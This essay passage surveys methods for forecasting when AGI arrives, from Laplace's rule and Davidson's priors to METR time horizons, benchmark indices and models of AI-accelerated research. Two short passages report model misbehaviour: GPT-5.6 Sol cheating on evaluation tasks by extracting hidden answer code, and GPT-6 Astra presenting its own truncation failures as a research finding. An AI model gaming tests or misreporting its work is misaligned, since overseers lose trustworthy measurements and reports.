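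Another popular claim, the Maes–Garreau law, holds that people predict exciting technologies for just before their own deaths, so that they will live to benefit. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it. If the law were true, older people would also tend to give nearer dates. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

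All of these results come from a narrow sample. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts in the edited collection and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to expect AI sooner than survey respondents do, by about a decade at the median, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*. Patterns in this collection could therefore be specific to people who like to make predictions.

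### Seventy years without success

The record also includes about 70 years without AGI, counting from 1956. Dividing successes by years is not a valid way to estimate the chance of AGI in a given year, since the same calculation would have ruled out every invention until someone made it. For AGI it gives 0/70, or a zero chance next year and every year after that.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule for events that have never happened. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After n trials with s successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

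(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If each calendar year is a trial, the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 give AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving in 2027, or about 1.4%. The chance falls slightly with each further failure, to 1/73 for 2028 and so on. The probability of fifteen more years without AGI is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 85/86 = 71/86,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 15/86 chance, about 17%, that AGI arrives by the end of 2041. The median date is 2097, since the rule gives a 50% chance only after another 71 years.

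Laplace's rule uses almost no information, so it is easy to apply but gives odd results. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed quickly, yet the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*.

The result for the first ten years also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if each lasts a month. After seventy years the length hardly matters, because counting 840 failed months instead of 70 failed years raises the chance of AGI by 2041 only from 17.4% to 17.6%. The excessive optimism about the first year matters more, because it still raises today's estimate.

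### Choosing better assumptions

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but replaces Laplace's assumptions with more realistic ones. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting probability based on some general knowledge about technology but not on how close today's AI is to AGI. The forecaster chooses when serious attempts began, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and what counts as a trial. A fourth input, which Davidson mostly leaves at Laplace's value, sets how quickly failures lower the estimate.

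With that value, if the first trial had a 1/N chance and n trials have failed, the probability of success within the next k trials is

k / (N + n + k − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose a more sensible N, Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases, known as reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies** that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and derives a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
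- **Technologies that transformed work and society**. These are so rare that Davidson puts the chance for AGI below 1/130.
- **Other technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020**. If each had a high chance of success, the method would predict an implausible flood of breakthroughs, so Davidson sets a limit of 1/100 or lower.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures**. Mathematicians settle about one in 170 of those still open each year. The data are good, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

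Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. He favors a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of the first attempt. The next table repeats the calculation for the end of 2026 and includes 2000 as an alternative starting date, because computing power comparable to the human brain became affordable around then.

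| Chance in the first year | AGI in 2027, counting from 1956 | AGI by end of 2041, counting from 1956 | AGI by end of 2041, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 17% | 36% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 8% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 4% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

The starting date makes a large difference under Laplace's rule and almost none with Davidson's central value. Someone who expected AGI to be hard from the beginning learns little from seventy failures, which lower a chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. If that person now thinks AGI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving in 2027, most of the pessimism must come from a belief that AGI would probably take many centuries, rather than from the record of failure.

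The choice of trial matters more. Progress may depend on the amount of research more than on the number of years, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems. A doubling then contains about 70 trials, whether it takes ten years or six months, so faster growth means more trials per year.

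In 2021, Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining these and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8%, but considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that a probability for one is meaningless. Research indeed doesn't consist of separate attempts with the same chance of success, but Davidson argues in his report that this simplification affects the results far less than the inputs do. When he modeled AGI as a series of steps instead, the yearly chances started much lower but came within a factor of two of those from the simpler model after a few decades.

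The more serious limitation is that the method leaves out evidence such as how capable current AI systems are. In 2021, Davidson thought its near-term probabilities were too high because AI systems were then far less capable than AGI. AI has improved a great deal since, so leaving out this evidence could now make the probabilities too low.

### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

People often exaggerate the history of failed predictions when they use it to dismiss any near date for human-level AI. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012, only 15 of the 95 predictions they had collected had failed, and most of the rest had not yet come due. In AI Impacts' edited collection, the median date by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not is 2037, so at least half of those predictions are still open.

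The failures do justify distrust of dates that rest on intuition. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. People forecasting AGI have no such practice. Always saying "twenty years" is also uninformative, even when it turns out to be right. If AGI arrived in 2030, someone who had said "within twenty years" every year since 1956 would have been wrong 54 times and then right every time from 2010 onward, without having learned anything.

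But the past failures can't show that AGI is still far away. Whether it arrives in 2028 or 2128, there would still have been seventy years without it, and Simon's and Minsky's deadlines would still have passed. The record is only indirect evidence of when AGI will arrive, because it suggests how hard the problem is, and Davidson's calculation shows how weak that evidence can be.

For the same reason, the old failures can't refute a forecast based on new measurements. Simon had no measurements of how AI's abilities were growing, and many later forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. A critic of a forecast based on tested abilities has to find a fault in the tests or in the step from the tests to the date. The best early critics likewise examined the basis for the predictions. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods AI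 researchers were using, and Muehlhauser considers that critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

A forecast based on measurements can still be wrong, however. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal production doubled and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal production was a poor guide to progress in general. Armstrong and Sotala similarly argue that a trend in effort or computing hardware can predict AGI only if reaching AGI takes more of the same work and no new ideas, an assumption that forecasters often don't defend.

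Forecasters can combine the record with new evidence. Suppose that some measurement is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2041 as if it does not. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule starts with odds of 15 to 71, and the measurement raises them to 150 to 71, a probability of 68%. A forecaster who uses Davidson's central value starts with odds of 15 to 369, and the same measurement raises the probability only to 29%. The two would still disagree, but each could say how much stronger the evidence would have to be to change their mind. To reach 68%, the second forecaster would need a measurement about 52 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2041 as if it does not.

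## Extrapolating a measured trend in AI ability

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other measurement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks.) Turning the trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic, but it is much harder to decide what the horizon measures, how long the trend will last, and what task length would matter.

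### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish it as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. An AI model then tries each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.

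Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can take the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 0.8.

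The two readings can be far apart. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Those figures make b about 0.53, and the same curve then predicts 90% success only on tasks of up to 13 minutes, and 99% on tasks of up to eight seconds. The last figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. Even so, a model with a 14-hour horizon at 50% can still need someone to check its work on one-hour tasks, because it fails about one in five of them.

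A time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

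### From one hour to 27 hours

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. The seven-month doubling time for the whole period didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models now scored lower and newer ones higher. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A forecaster who had used the 165-day figure would have had to move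 every date earlier, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

The next few models were too capable for the revised test to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval spans 13 months of progress. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

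When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more attempts to cheat than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted runs in which the model cheated.

METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months.

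### Working out a date

The time until the horizon reaches some target is

doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

A work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. Starting in November 2026, doublings of 3.6 months each would take about 22 months and end in September 2028. At seven months each, they would take about 43 months and end in mid-2030. The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths.

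| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Half a work-year (1,000 hours) | 5.2 | June 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | September 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | Mid-2032 |

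These dates are for when public models will succeed half the time on tasks like METR's. They aren't forecasts of when AI will replace researchers, and they are even further from being forecasts of when it will cause harm.

### How much errors in the human timings matter

The people METR times have little background on the task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. For some tasks, people were allowed to use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that this would shorten the human times and make METR's horizons lower. METR also averages only successful attempts, and uses estimates where it has no good timings.

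*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

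This is fairly reassuring for forecasting a date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if every horizon were wrong by that much, the work-year date would move by only about four months at the current rate. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if, for example, METR had timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for it.

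*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes a problem that does affect the rate. Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

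Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes in METR's revised figures, and early 2025. A trend line that includes those years could therefore overstate how fast progress will be on longer tasks. As a rough check, we can start from March 2025, when the horizon was one hour. It reached 27 hours 20 months later, which is 4.8 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would reach a work-year in January 2029. This suggests that the rapid growth isn't just an effect of the easy stretch, though the harder tasks METR added in 2026 make even this comparison uncertain.

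### Too few long tasks

METR had timed people to measure the length of only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January test. The main reason is cost. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million.

Testing costs more as the horizon grows. Fifty tasks of 2,000 hours each, with two people per task, would take 200,000 hours, or 100 work-years. Even if METR could pay for that, models would probably have improved before the last person finished. Forecasts of a work-year horizon therefore extend the trend far beyond any task on which testers can compare people and AI in the usual way, and METR may never be able to confirm directly that a model has reached that horizon.

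### If the trend bends

METR compared several curves in its original paper and found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever faster. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and without one the data can't show where the curve would flatten. The good exponential fit doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue, because the same data can't rule out a future plateau.

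Todd describes an argument for faster growth. A model that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting several weeks may already have most of the skills it needs for tasks lasting several months. A reader replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks isn't ready to guide a large project for years. The argument therefore doesn't hold in every case, but AI models needn't acquire skills in the same order as people. Help from AI with AI research could also speed up the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated this possibility at one company.

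*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, expected growth to slow back towards the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total supply of computing, and after 2030 continued growth in that supply would cost trillions of dollars. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet, though it could still come in 2027.

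The next table shows how different assumptions change the date for a work-year.

| Assumption | Date for a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | April 2028 |
| 2.9 months per doubling (METR's January figure for models since 2024) | May 2028 |
| 3.6 months per doubling | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | April 2029 |
| 3.6 months until the end of 2027, then seven | June 2029 |
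| 3.6 months, measured at 80% success | November 2029 |
| Seven months per doubling | Mid-2030 |

In the first row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Taken literally, the curve implies that AI could do tasks of any length by November 2029. Such a curve may describe the next few doublings well, but a forecaster needs a reason to think it will hold beyond them, because the date comes mostly from the curve's shape.

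The 80% row assumes that the 50% and 80% readings stay a factor of 14 apart, as in Todd's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months at the faster rate. METR says the two trends have been very similar. But several commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% readings of early 2026 lay close to an older, slower trend while the 50% readings had jumped. One of them linked to a comment in which a METR researcher suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. If the 80% horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach a work-year in about September 2032.

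Which success rate to use depends on the work. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as is often the case in programming, a model that succeeds half the time can be very useful. For a job in which a hidden mistake could ruin months of work, even an 80% success rate may be too low.

### Work that a program can't score

METR can score a task automatically only if it has a clear right answer or a measurable result. Much of a researcher's work has neither, such as choosing a question that deserves six months of effort. That skill is also hard to teach by reinforcement learning, because it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was good.

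METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results describe current ability and don't show that progress has stopped. METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the test-design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. But a few grades from human judges aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

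*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, supports the same caution. It found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models on them. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML, although it had too little early data there to be sure. METR's work in other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels. A forecaster can therefore assume with some confidence that ability in other kinds of work is moving in the same direction, but not that the 27-hour figure applies there.

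### How long a task would replace a researcher?

There is no agreed threshold for task length, as the AI Futures Project has acknowledged about its own automated coder milestone. A researcher's year usually consists of many smaller projects, although a work-year seems a natural threshold because companies hire people by the year. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't be split up easily, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. If most research projects last a month, a work-month may be the better threshold, which would move the forecast date a year earlier.

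The threshold could also be far higher. An experienced researcher has years of knowledge about what has failed, works with colleagues, and notices when the goal itself is wrong. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

This disagreement matters less if the trend is faster. Going from work-month tasks to ten-work-year tasks takes 6.9 doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling and four years at seven months. At the faster rate, the milestone should arrive between late 2027 and late 2029 if some task length in that range is enough. But anyone who thinks replacing a researcher takes something the tests don't measure has no reason to accept any date in the table.

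### A second trend from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, so it depends less than METR's horizon on any single set of tasks. It also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Because both measures sped up together, METR's choice of tasks is less likely to explain the change. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on the kind of checkable work that companies train for.

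A single score also hides differences that matter for a forecast. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164. The second comparison is more relevant to forecasting when AI will automate programming.

The index alone doesn't produce a date, since no known score corresponds to being able to replace a researcher. Its points also have no obvious meaning outside the index. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measures of AI ability, unlike the Celsius scale, don't have units of equal size. The same models could gain a steady number of ECI points each year while their time horizons multiplied by ten, and neither pattern would prove that "ability" itself was growing steadily or exponentially.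 Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by predicting something concrete, such as success on a named kind of task.

Some people convert ECI scores into time horizons instead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the two companies. At 80% success and with matched models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

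Part of that gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's measured horizon in November was about the same length, at 27 hours, but that was for 50% success, and the horizon for 80% success should be considerably shorter. The internal figures also have problems. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, has published less data. Even so, a large gap is likely to remain. Going from a 12-minute horizon to one of a work-year takes 13.3 doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling would end in late 2030. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than in the extrapolations, which would make the date later still.

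### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

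Models may have met the easier standards first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark of separate coding tasks could easily miss that mistake, because the code may have run as written.

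The November round provided a direct check on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

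This is a small test at one organization, and Epoch's staff decided what counted as good work. Still, two models with nearly the same index score can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are to an employer. A forecast that predicts the replacement of researchers from a benchmark trend alone leaves out that difference.

Epoch's average could also mislead in the other direction. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay well below 100% even as AI does more and more of the work. A trend based on these scores should therefore include the retired tasks.

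## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

A trend line takes the pace of progress as given. If AI does part of the work of improving AI, the pace rises with ability, and a milestone that looks distant on the trend line can be close. Suppose a milestone is five years of progress away at the old pace. If the pace never changes, it arrives in five years. If the pace doubles every year because each generation of AI helps to build the next, it arrives after T years, where

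(2^T − 1) / ln 2 = 5,

which gives about 2.2 years. Someone who checked after 14 months, with a year still to go, would find that AI had covered only about a third of the distance.

The main dispute in AI forecasting is whether the pace will rise like this. The answer depends on how much AI speeds up research today, how fast that speed-up is growing, and when a shortage of chips or good ideas will limit it.

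### Models based on computing power

Earlier models mostly left out the feedback loop. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's draft report is known as "biological anchors" because it used biology to guess how many calculations the training would take. The lowest of these guesses, or anchors, was about 10^24 operations, the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. The highest was about 10^41, the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave the most weight to anchors that started from a neural network as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need.

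Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would get more efficient and companies would spend more, and used these projections to estimate when a company could afford the necessary computation. The median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

The projections for chips and spending were fairly accurate, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% in the report. That 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition. Over ten years, improvement of 30% a year cuts the computing needed for a given result 14-fold, while 200% a year cuts it 59,000-fold. Critics argued mostly about the anchors, but the 30% figure caused much of the forecast's error.

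In 2023 Tom Davidson added the missing feedback loop to a model of this kind by letting AI do a growing share of the research on chips and software, which speeds up further progress in AI. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

### Why AI 2027 chose 2027

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues relies on the same loop but starts from coding tests instead of the brain. They extrapolated METR's time horizon, assuming that each doubling would take less time than the last, and had a "superhuman coder" arrive in March 2027. This AI could do the work of a company's best programmer, faster and in many copies at once.

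For each later step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI at that point. They guessed, for example, that people would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one far beyond any human. At 25 times the normal pace, that takes about nine months, and less if the pace keeps rising. In the story, the superhuman researcher arrives in August 2027 and superintelligence four months later. The story's fast pace therefore comes mostly from guessed speed-ups, which nobody had measured.

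According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario's date at 2027, Kokotajlo's most likely year, partly "because it would be annoying to change", even though his median had moved to 2028. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, so events should move more slowly about four times out of five.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the scenario the best-researched argument for short timelines, but names a rule from computing that threatens it. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes

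1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With 90% of research sped up without limit, the total gain is tenfold. A 250-fold gain, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected late in the scenario, requires that no more than 0.4% of the work stay at its old speed. A superhuman researcher would leave none of the thinking to people, which answers much of the objection, but experiments would still take time to run.

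In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal criticised the equations behind the coding date. In one important version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that date is 45 months away. It is the same whether today's horizon is an hour or a second, so the forecast barely depends on its main measurement and is hardly an extrapolation of it. titotal also found that the curve was a poor fit to METR's earlier data.

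Eli Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that can do any task people can do, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI arrives, the curve has to become infinite at some finite date. This is a good argument that the doublings will speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that they were already doing so in 2025, or by 10% each time.

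### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced those equations with the AI Futures Model. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and has three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates more of the coding as effective compute grows. Researchers can then set up more experiments, though the supply of chips still limits how many they can run. This stage ends with the automated coder.

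The second stage automates what the modelers call research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and understanding their results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress from the same number of experiments, so taste is especially valuable when chips are scarce. The model places AI's taste on the range found among human researchers and raises it as effective compute grows. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

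In the third stage, AI does all the research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of the software's efficiency takes four months. If better researchers outweigh harder ideas and each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 18 months. If the two effects cancel out, they take 40 months. If harder ideas outweigh better researchers and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, they take more than eight and a half years.

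In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. This makes very fast explosions less likely.

The table shows how much of the model rests on measurement.

| Input | Value in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | Mostly measured |
| Horizon an automated coder needs, at 80% success | One work-year (Kokotajlo) | Judgment |
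| Coding uplift today | 2x (Kokotajlo) | Judgment between a trial and staff surveys |
| Doubling time of the gain from AI | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Staff surveys, adjusted by judgment |
| Coding uplift of an automated coder | 20x (Kokotajlo) | Judgment |
| How fast research taste improves | Differs by forecaster | Judgment |

The second row shows that some inputs are only loosely constrained. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the milestone more than six months earlier.

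Dissatisfaction with this input led the forecasters to a second method, based on coding uplift. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain is one (the uplift minus one), and an automated coder with an uplift of 20 would have a gain of 19. Kokotajlo's values for the gain today and its doubling time give

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028, counting from August 2026.

The date depends a lot on how large the uplift is today. With an uplift of 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the same formula gives September 2027. With 1.04x, the low end of a METR trial, it gives spring 2030. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 moves the date to November 2027, while raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x moves it only to September 2028.

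A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, knowing roughly what the other methods had produced, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

Forecasters using the same model reached very different conclusions in August. Their median dates for an automated coder, assuming development as fast as technically possible, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to dates after April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance to dates after October 2070.

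### How much faster does AI make researchers?

Surveys of AI companies' own staff give the largest estimates of uplift. Anthropic's employees first reported a coding uplift of 1.25x, then 4x seven months later, in April 2026. The gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months instead, partly because the newest model in the survey was ahead of the trend and partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

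An employee's claim to be "four times as productive" with AI is ambiguous. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a strict reading. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical employees who each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt calls this measure serial labor acceleration and thought a value of 4x very unlikely.

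Survey answers are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence of overall risk, because of the small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Trials avoid that problem but have others. METR's later trial found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected to gain most from AI were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. A newer design avoids this by giving every participant an AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight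 hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AIs on a single task that a program can score, so it doesn't show the uplift over having no AI, or the uplift on a whole research project.

Output is another possible measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Under a standard economic formula in which coding accounts for half of research, eight times as much code of equal quality would yield 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

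### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of these figures describe how fast people work. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that improvement was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

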